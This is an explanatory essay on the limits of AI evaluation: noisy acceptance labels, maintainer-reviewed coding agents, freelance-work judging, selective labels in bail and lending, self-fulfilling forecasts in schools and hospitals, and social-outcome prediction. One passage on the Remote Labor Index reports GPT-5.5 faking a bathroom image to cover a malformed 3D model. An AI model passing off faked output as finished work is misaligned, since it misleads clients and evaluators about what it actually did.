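Two extreme cases show why. Every paper might have either a 13% or an 87% chance of acceptance, in which case a perfect forecaster would be right 87% of the time. Or 46% of papers might be coin tosses, and the outcomes of the rest might be certain. The coin tosses alone would produce an acceptance rate of 23%, about the real rate, so practically all the other papers would be certain to be rejected. A perfect forecaster could then do no better than the program that rejects everything.

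The truth is probably somewhere in between. The area chairs, who recommend decisions on papers, could mark a decision as borderline. If we count borderline mismatches as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16.0% of papers, which suggests that many of the disputed papers were near the acceptance threshold. The limit may also be lower than 87%. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the calculation counts these as rejections both committees agreed on. Excluding those papers, the disagreement is 26.6% and the highest possible limit is about 84%.

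An AI reviewer that matches 80% of decisions might therefore be close to perfect or have a lot of room to improve. A score of 95% on a random sample of such papers would be a reason to look for a leak. The system might have received text written after the decision, which is also the mistake in predicting a verdict from the judgment. The final versions of accepted papers, for instance, often name the conference.

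Acceptance determines where a paper appears, but it is only a proxy label for the paper's merit. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. The chairs suggest that measuring a paper's merits objectively may be impossible.

The requirements for acceptance also varied. The conference accepted a paper in the experiment if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which added 92 papers. A benchmark built from the official list would not distinguish these papers, which had two chances at acceptance, from the others.

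Some narrower questions about a paper, such as whether a proof contains a mistake, have answers that don't depend on a committee's judgement. A benchmark of papers with known mistakes could therefore test one part of an AI reviewer's job without using acceptance decisions. Whether a flaw is fatal, however, is a judgement. The conference rejected four papers for what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted them, and the committees disagreed about whether flaws in two other papers were fatal.

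### Code that passes the tests and code that gets merged

Coding benchmarks usually replace the institution's decision with automatic tests. The tests can be too strict because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* observes, developers wrote them to check one particular change. They can also be too lenient, because a project's maintainers care about more than whether the tests pass.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR's staff had earlier judged a few AI-written changes themselves, but for this study they recruited four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know who or what had written each one.

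The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On this scale, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Dividing by 68% is a rough correction. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. At 55%, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still large. The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept one bad change in ten, a model with a raw rate of 34% produces good changes 41% of the time, not 50%, and the gap is larger than METR reports.

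How to interpret the gap depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the automatic tests had passed code that didn't work. In others the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those changes deserved to pass the tests, and the maintainers rejected them under an additional standard. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

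Part of the disagreement over human changes was probably about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated those changes 90% ready on average. But when METR counted any change rated more than 80% ready as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so fussy reviewing doesn't explain the gap.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the measured gap is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

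### The judgement of a reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's and vote on whether it is acceptable. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agent's work must fulfil the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

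This differs from asking maintainers about a merge because maintainers have the authority to accept code, even though their decisions in METR's study had no effect. The reasonable client is imaginary, and the evaluators apply a standard much as a jury does when it decides what a reasonable person would have done. The benchmark therefore measures whether work meets that standard as the evaluators understand it, and the label does not record an institutional fact about any sale.

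Scale Labs report 94.4% agreement among evaluators, but evaluators can agree almost that often by chance when nearly all the work fails. At the benchmark's launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. If two evaluators each passed 3% of projects at random, they would agree 94.2% of the time. With a success rate of 41%, chance agreement would be only 52%, so measuring agreement again on today's best agents would be much more informative.

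Success rates have risen that far. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise is due partly to better models and partly to changes in the test setup. By July, the organisers had raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

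The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an automated judge, tuned so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one. The judge was then too lenient on newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its real 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at using the kind of software needed to do that. Tuning the judge to past human decisions made its overall pass rate match on the old models but did not make it check the work as a client would.

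Real employers may also want more than a reasonable client does. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a test of six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This doesn't contradict the 41.3%, because the tasks were different. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, had already warned that the index's projects are self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

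### Learning the judge instead of the law

Irreducible error depends on the inputs, and one useful input is the name of the person who decides. Suppose a court assigns similar claims at random between two judges. One grants 30% of them and the other grants 70%, and nothing in the files helps predict which claims either judge will grant. A system that doesn't know the judge's name can't do better than 50% accuracy. Given the name, it can reach 70% by predicting that the first judge will refuse every claim and the second will grant every claim.

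This system has reached the highest accuracy possible without knowing any law. A lawyer deciding whether to settle would still find it useful. But if the court used it to draft decisions, it would preserve the difference between the judges, and claimants would have good reason to complain. Removing the judges' names might not help, because the system could infer them from the district or the style of the documents.

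To find out what a system has learned, researchers can change one detail of a case at a time. An answer about what the rules require should change if an appeal arrives on day 31 instead of day 30, but not if the judge has a different name. In the benefits office, the system that copies the staff's practice would give the same answer on both days, while the system that applies the deadline would not. Someone with legal training has to decide which details should matter, and lawyers will sometimes disagree about that too.

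## Decisions that hide or change the outcome

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Court files show only which released defendants missed a hearing. This is the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes we can observe. Banks have the same problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. So do hospitals, because a test that no doctor ordered has no result.

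Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants and releases 700 of them. A model predicts whether each of the 1,000 would miss court if released, and it is right about 560 of the 700. Its accuracy on released defendants is therefore 80%. If it is wrong about all 300 jailed defendants, its accuracy on everyone is 56%, and if it is right about all 300, its accuracy is 86%. More generally, if the court releases a share $r$ of defendants and the model has accuracy $a$ on them, its accuracy $A$ on everyone satisfies

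$$ra\;\le\;A\;\le\;ra+(1-r)$$

The range is as wide as the share of defendants in jail. A million cases from the same court would make the 80% very precise, but the range would still be 30 points wide. An ordinary confidence interval does not include this uncertainty.

The 80% is sound for defendants whom judges released, but a court that wants help in choosing whom to release needs to know how the model does on everyone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data learns how likely an outcome is among people for whom a human decision-maker already expected it, which here means people whom a judge thought fit for release. Better records would not supply the missing outcomes for detained defendants. A court that uses arrests as a proxy for offences, by contrast, at least has a label for each released defendant.

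### Assumptions that narrow the range

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, express the possible assumptions as limits on a single quantity. For defendants with the same recorded details $x$, it is the difference between the jailed and the released in their chance of missing court if released:

$$\delta(x)=P(\text{miss}\mid\text{jailed},x)-P(\text{miss}\mid\text{released},x)$$

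With no limit on $\delta$, the accuracy in the example could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. To see what a limit does, suppose the model's prediction is the only recorded detail, and the 1,000 defendants divide as follows.

| Model's prediction | Released | Released and missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will miss court | 140 | 84 (60%) | 180 |
| Will appear | 560 | 84 (15%) | 120 |

The strongest assumption is that $\delta$ is zero, meaning that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same prediction. The model is then correct for 60% of the 180 and 85% of the 120, or 210 people in total, and its accuracy on everyone is 77%. This is below 80% because the judges jailed a larger share of the defendants for whom the model is less accurate.

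Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if judges act on relevant information that is not in the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges instead of single numbers. To get a single number, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap, meaning every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The law can prevent overlap. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to compare the jailed ones with.

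A milder assumption is that jailed defendants would miss court at between 1 and 1.5 times the rate of released defendants with the same prediction. The model's accuracy on all defendants then lies between 76.1% and 82.4%. This range is much narrower than the original one, but the upper limit of 1.5 needs justification.

Researchers can also calculate how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how large a hidden difference would eliminate this gap, so that people who know the loan market can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. Lending data are selected twice, because the bank must approve the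 loan and the applicant must accept its terms.

A related outcome that is recorded for everyone can narrow the range too. Someone refused a mortgage may still have a credit card, and a lender can see whether they defaulted on it. Suppose card default and mortgage default match for 90% of accepted applicants, and 20% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the match is also 90% among the refused, between 10% and 30% of them would have defaulted on a mortgage. This range assumes that the two outcomes match equally often in both groups, which the data cannot confirm.

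Some researchers fill in missing labels when experts agree. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), this approach assumes a bad outcome for cases that several decision-makers would consistently reject. The assumption is reasonable when each expert independently sees the same danger, but poor when a rule forces them to agree, as with the murder defendants in New Hampshire.

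If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, the most lenient judge's cases are especially informative about a model's accuracy. Suppose this judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and the model is right about 72 of those released and wrong about 18. The other 10 are in jail, so the model's predictions about them can't be checked. Its accuracy on this judge's defendants is therefore between 72% and 82%. Random assignment gives every judge the same mix of defendants on average, so with enough cases the same range applies to the whole court.

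### Comparing lenient and strict judges

The best-known use of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) asked whether an algorithm could improve on judges' bail decisions. They used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013, including 758,027 defendants whom a judge had to decide whether to release. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. The algorithm predicted failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

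The method removes people from the group that lenient judges released. Suppose lenient judges release 800 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of those released miss court, while strict judges release 700 of 1,000 similar defendants and 100 miss court. The algorithm picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judges' 800, and the researchers treat them as jailed. If 40 of those 100 missed court, 80 missed hearings remain among 700 releases, which is 20 fewer than under the strict judges, with the same number of people jailed. Every outcome in this comparison comes from the records, because the algorithm never releases anyone whom a judge jailed.

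Kleinberg and colleagues found that strict judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would have released. By following the algorithm, the strict judges could have reduced missed hearings by the same amount while jailing only about half as many extra people.

Judges have information that the algorithm lacks. Two defendants may have identical files, but one has family in the courtroom and the other has just told the judge about plans to leave the state. The method partly addresses this problem, since lenient judges had already seen and released everyone in the comparison. But it assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using what they see. The method also tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, because the 200 people whom the lenient judges jailed stay in jail. An algorithm working alone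 might have released some of them.

The study's most quoted results are that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. These results depend more heavily on assumptions because either change would involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar files. They repeated the calculation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar files. Rambachan and colleagues classify this kind of estimate as a single point from the range that the data allow.

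Judges may also care about something other than missed hearings. New York law required them to consider only the risk of flight, but a judge who also worried about violence would look careless if evaluated only on missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and reported that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Jailing a defendant hides the outcome, so the case has no label. When a school helps a pupil after a warning, the case has a label, but the warning helped to produce it. This effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is called performativity.

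Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 pupils an 80% risk of dropping out. The school puts all of them on a programme that halves the risk, and 40 drop out. When checked against the records, the model's warnings appear wrong for the 60 pupils who graduated. Without the programme, they would have appeared wrong for only 20.

A second model might predict that all 100 pupils will graduate, so a school that relied on it would not help them. Each model's accuracy depends on which model the school was using when the records were made.

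| Model in use | Pupils who drop out | Accuracy of the warning model | Accuracy of the optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning model | 40 | 40% | 60% |
| Optimistic model | 80 | 80% | 20% |

Whichever model the school uses, the other one looks better in the records. A school that relied on a benchmark built from the first row would replace the warning model with one that helps nobody.

Scoring each model only on the data from its own use gives the warning model 40% and the optimistic model 20%. But a more effective programme would lower the warning model's score. If the programme reduced the risk to 10%, the warning model would be correct for only 10 pupils in its own use, while the optimistic model would still be correct for 20.

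### Performative risk and stable models

Expected error assumes that the population stays the same whatever the model predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

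$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model on its own results leaves it unchanged. A model can have one of the two properties without the other, as in this lending version of the paper's coin-tossing example. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of troubled borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. But it charges higher interest to borrowers it rates as risky and lower interest to the rest. This pushes each group's default rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between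 the bank's forecast for that group and 50%.

A model that forecasts 70% and 30% leads to default rates of 74% and 26%. If the bank retrains the model on those results, the new forecasts lead to rates of 74.8% and 25.2%. After more rounds of retraining, the forecasts and the rates settle at 75% and 25%, and the model is stable. Its performative risk, measured by squared error, is 0.1875.

The optimal model forecasts default rates of about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. These forecasts are too extreme, but the performative risk is lower, at 0.183, because more extreme interest rates make the borrowers more predictable. The loss doesn't include the harm to people who default because of their interest rate.

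Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Outside those conditions, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, so they look for ways to reduce performative risk directly.

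The school can easily end up with no stable model. Suppose it offers the programme to every pupil whose forecast risk of dropping out is at least 50%. The warning model forecasts 80% for a group of pupils, they get help, and 40% drop out. After retraining on that result, the model forecasts 40% for similar pupils the following year, so they get no help and 80% drop out. The next retraining raises the forecast to 80% again, and the cycle repeats.

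A more gradual policy does allow a stable forecast. If each pupil's chance of a place equals the forecast risk $p$, the dropout rate is $0.8-0.4p$, which equals $p$ at about 57%. The forecast is then accurate, but 57 pupils drop out, compared with 40 if everyone got a place, and the forecast was meant to help the school reduce dropout. Zezulka and Genin make this objection to forecasts designed only to come true in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025).

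### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Some forecasts cause the outcome they predict. Suppose that of 100 patients, 50 would survive with intensive treatment and only 10 without it. A model wrongly forecasts a 90% chance of death even with treatment. The doctors judge treatment futile and withhold it, and 90 patients die. The forecast matches the recorded death rate, although 40 of those patients would have lived with treatment.

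Zezulka and Genin consider self-fulfilling forecasts of high risk more insidious than self-defeating forecasts of low risk, because people at least learn of a problem when a forecast fails. In their example, from Swiss records, workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places in the most effective training programmes, though they stood to benefit most. If a policy denied places to people because their predicted risk was high, it would produce the predicted long-term unemployment and so seem justified.

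Their example of low risk is a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Patients with a history of asthma had a lower predicted risk of death than others because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model trained on these records could score highly on a test set from the same hospital. But if doctors then used its forecasts to decide who could go home, they would withdraw the care that had kept the asthmatics' risk low.

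Whether these effects are good depends on the outcome. We usually want a forecast of high risk to prompt action that prevents the outcome, and a forecast of low risk to come true. Measuring accuracy means counting every forecast that fails as an error and every one that comes true as correct, whichever result we wanted.

Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting the outcome under each available decision. For the 100 pupils, that means an 80% risk of dropping out without the programme and a 40% risk with it. "This pupil is at high risk" could mean that the pupil will drop out unless somebody helps, or that the pupil will drop out even with help. Giving both forecasts makes clear which is meant. The pair is harder to test, though, because each pupil either gets the programme or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing, as it is for a jailed defendant.

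### Wisconsin's school warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time, then labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils across four cohorts. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80.

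A high-risk label should make graduation more likely if schools respond to it with tutoring or counselling. To test this, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the system's cut-off. These pupils have almost the same score and should be alike in other ways, but only those on one side get the label. The difference in their graduation rates therefore estimates the label's effect.

Labeling students high risk rather than moderate risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Labeling them moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

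The estimate combines the effects of any help and any discouragement. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), a former pupil objected that calling children "high risk" amounts to "not even giving them a chance". If teachers expect less of pupils with the label, it could make those pupils more likely to drop out, even as tutoring reduces the risk.

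The system's scores also consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Successful help could produce this pattern, but it probably explains little of it here. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the score was around 0.35 for White pupils, a gap of 45 points, and around 0.6 for non-White pupils. The top of the confidence interval for the estimated effect is 11.6 points, far smaller than the gap for White pupils. That estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off. Pupils with very low scores may have gained more, but they would have had to gain several times as much to explain the gap.

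Performativity therefore explains little of the system's miscalibration. Nearly 70 in every 100 high-risk pupils graduate despite the warning. If the label raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, about five of them graduate because of it, and the other 65 or so would have graduated anyway.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals use similar warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Here doctors' decisions can affect the model's inputs as well as the outcome. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and may start antibiotics, and both go into the records the model uses for its next prediction.

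University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of one such model. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model gave patients who developed sepsis higher risk scores than patients who didn't only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the model's apparent skill on later data therefore seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried. Those later predictions may be accurate, but doctors learn little new from them.

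An early alert may change the outcome. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a trial of 598 patients in late 2019. Doctors saw the alerts for 285 patients. For the other 313, the system recorded the time of each alert but showed nothing to staff. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours with silent ones. Patients whose alerts were visible also spent more days outside hospital over the next 28 days.

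Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients who trigger an alert develop organ failure when doctors don't see the alert, and that 20 do when doctors see it and give antibiotics faster. If organ failure is the label, the same model appears to be right 30% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. The first group is the fairer test of the prediction because the alerts didn't affect treatment.

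Performativity can explain false alarms but not missed cases. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Some patients with alerts may have avoided sepsis because doctors acted quickly, but the missed patients had no alert that could have changed their outcome.

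An alert can also change who gets the diagnosis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after the departments introduced alerts from the COMPOSER model. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence of lower mortality. If the alerts also led doctors to notice milder cases, the average patient diagnosed with sepsis would have been less ill after the change, and mortality among these patients would have fallen even without better treatment. Comparing all emergency patients would avoid this problem, but the effect would be harder to detect because few of them have sepsis.

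### Logging decisions

The easiest fix is to record what people did in response to each prediction. Suppose 75 of the 100 pupils with a predicted 80% risk of dropping out get the programme. 30 of those 75 drop out, and so do 20 of the other 25. Only 50 of the 100 pupils drop out, so the 80% forecast looks much too high. With a record of who got help, an evaluator can look at the 25 pupils who did not and find that 20 of them, or 80%, dropped out.

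This works only if the 25 resemble the 75 in every relevant way that the log does not record. If counsellors left out pupils they privately thought would manage, the dropout rate among the 25 will be too low to represent the group. A useful log therefore includes the reasons for each decision as well as the score, the time and the help given.

Recording the help each person gets takes staff time and creates sensitive records about children or patients. But without a log, it is hard to learn which kind of help works. In Wisconsin, a high-risk label could lead to counselling, tutoring or other help, which might differ from school to school. Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the label itself, which doesn't separate the effects of different kinds of help. A log also can't make up for a lack of overlap. If every pupil with a high score gets the programme, there are no high-scoring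 pupils without it to compare them with.

### Randomising some decisions

Randomising some decisions creates the missing comparison. If the court in the opening example released a random 30 of the 300 defendants it would otherwise jail, researchers could estimate the model's accuracy on all 300. If the model were right about 21 of the 30, its estimated accuracy on all defendants would be 77%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The range would shrink from 30 points to about 10, without any assumption about what judges know.

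The experiment would lead to missed hearings, and possibly crimes, by people the judges had wanted to jail. If the 30 missed court at the same 42% rate as released defendants with the same predictions, about 13 of them would miss hearings. A court might therefore limit the experiment to borderline defendants, which would be safer but would leave the accuracy on everyone else unknown. The court would not need to jail anyone at random, because it can already see the outcomes of released defendants.

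A lottery is easier to defend when help is scarce. If the programme has 50 places for 100 equally eligible pupils, 50 will miss out however the school chooses them. With a lottery, the dropout rate among those 50 gives an estimate of what the forecast should have been, to within about 11 percentage points. If there are places for everyone, the same test means withholding help from 50 pupils, and about 20 more of them will drop out than if they had been helped. A bank can get similar information by approving a few random applicants below its usual standard and accepting the extra defaults.

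Courts that assign judges at random and systems with a sharp cut-off already provide some of this information without placing any extra burden on defendants or pupils, but it covers only part of the population. The Wisconsin comparison used 1,888 pupils near the high-risk cut-off, and its confidence interval was still nearly 14 points wide.

### Running a model silently

A hospital can also run a model without showing anyone its predictions, as one did for the 313 patients with silent alerts. The predictions then can't affect treatment, so the outcomes are what they would have been without the model. A test of sepsis warnings should also exclude predictions made after doctors began to suspect sepsis.

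Existing decisions still affect outcomes during a silent run. The pneumonia model would pass easily, because doctors would still send asthmatics to intensive care and the asthmatics would still survive. Its forecasts would become dangerous only when doctors used them to send patients home. The court's 300 jailed defendants would also stay in jail during a silent run, so they would still have no labels.

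If the model works, the people in the silent group miss its benefit. In the sepsis trial, their median wait for antibiotics was 0.7 hours longer. A silent test of a sepsis model can finish within months, but a silent test of forecasts made in eighth grade would take at least four years, until the pupils were due to graduate, and a whole cohort would go without warnings. Hospitals and schools also change, so an old silent test gradually becomes less informative. To continue checking a model in use, a hospital would have to keep silencing a small random share of its alerts, which becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the alerts help.

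## Whether low scores show that social outcomes cannot be predicted

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how life was going for 15-year-olds in several thousand American families. None did well, which led some social scientists to ask whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. A low score on this kind of benchmark may therefore reflect a limit that applies to any system, or a shortcoming that better data or methods should reduce.

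The contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a survey of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents, with interviews at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe running it after the survey team had collected the age 15 data but before the data were released. Participating teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the age 15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Because the outcomes had already happened, the predictions could not change them, whereas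 a school's warnings can change the outcomes they predict.

The final score came from families whose outcomes the teams had never seen:

$$R^2_{\text{holdout}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.03 for layoff, and about 0.05 for each of the other three outcomes. For grades, the typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average, since $\sqrt{1-0.19}=0.9$.

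A model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many other submissions. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome or a close proxy measured at age 9.

### How much information a low score can hide

A score of 0.03 looks like total failure, but for a yes/no outcome it need not be. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 21% of carers in the training data had been laid off. Suppose a model correctly divides the families into two equal halves, one with a 14% risk of layoff and the other with a 28% risk. Its score is

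$$\frac{0.07^2}{0.21\times0.79}\approx0.03$$

This model identifies the half of families whose carers are twice as likely to be laid off as carers in the other half. An agency that offered help only to that half would reach two-thirds of the carers who were going to be laid off. But it would be a mistake to tell any one of these families that a layoff was coming, because 72% of them would not have one.

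The scores are also hard to compare across outcomes. Only 6% of the training families had been evicted. A model that correctly gave half of them a 1% risk and the other half an 11% risk would score 0.04, even though one half had eleven times the risk of the other.

### From low scores to a limit

The scores indicate a limit on prediction only if the Challenge met Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for such a claim: varied models, enough data, the relevant inputs and soundly measured outcomes.

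The models varied, but their predictions were similar. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Errors depended far more on the family than on the method, and combining submissions barely helped. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, have since trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on the same survey, with results similar to the winners'. So a standard method probably would not have won by a wide margin. But every team trained on the same 2,121 families, so a shortage of data could also explain why they all did badly.

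Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a model $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

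Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical inputs. Learning error is the model's failure to find the average outcome for those people. The Challenge measured only the sum of the two, which for grades was 81% of the error from guessing the average grade for everyone. If irreducible error accounts for 75 of those 81 points, the best possible score is 0.25. If it accounts for 40, the best possible score is 0.60, and a model trained on a much larger survey might get close to it.

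Learning error is probably large, because even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 families. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Measuring more variables would reduce irreducible error, though it could also make learning harder.

The outcomes were self-reported, so they contain mistakes, but this probably matters less. If a fifth of the variation in reported grades were random misreporting, a perfect predictor of real grades would score 0.80 on reported grades, and a model that scores 0.19 on reported grades would score about 0.24 on real ones. Noise does seem to have some effect, since Cantrell and colleagues found that scales combining several answers had a median score of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

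### Interviews with forty families

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), explains that they also included children with less surprising grades for comparison. The lead interviewer in each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

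Some causes could not have been in the data because they came after age 9. Bella had a happy childhood and stable parents, but then her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle and eventually left school. Three other children, whose grades are on a scale from 1 to 4, show how varied the causes were.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed | Why the data missed it |
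|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | Attended online school from the basement for one term and played video games | Happened after age 9 |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | An elderly neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents housed her | The survey didn't ask |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Fought physically with her mother, who sometimes threw her out | The lowest answer available was "not very close" |

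The target was also a problem in Charles's case, because the survey asked about his grades in one bad term, and he got As in later years.

Lundberg and colleagues did not find any short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. This negative result is useful, but the interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source. Families already know how things turned out, so it is easy to find an event that seems to explain the outcome. A father's death might seem to explain a child's poor grades, for example, but some children whose fathers died presumably kept their grades up.

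Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this unpredictable, because a forecast made when Bella was 14 might have included her father's death. Lundberg and colleagues would accept this point, since they define irreducible error relative to a particular task. But they expect low predictability to be normal for forecasts from long-running surveys, whereas Yan and Rahal think nobody can know how close current models are to the best achievable accuracy.

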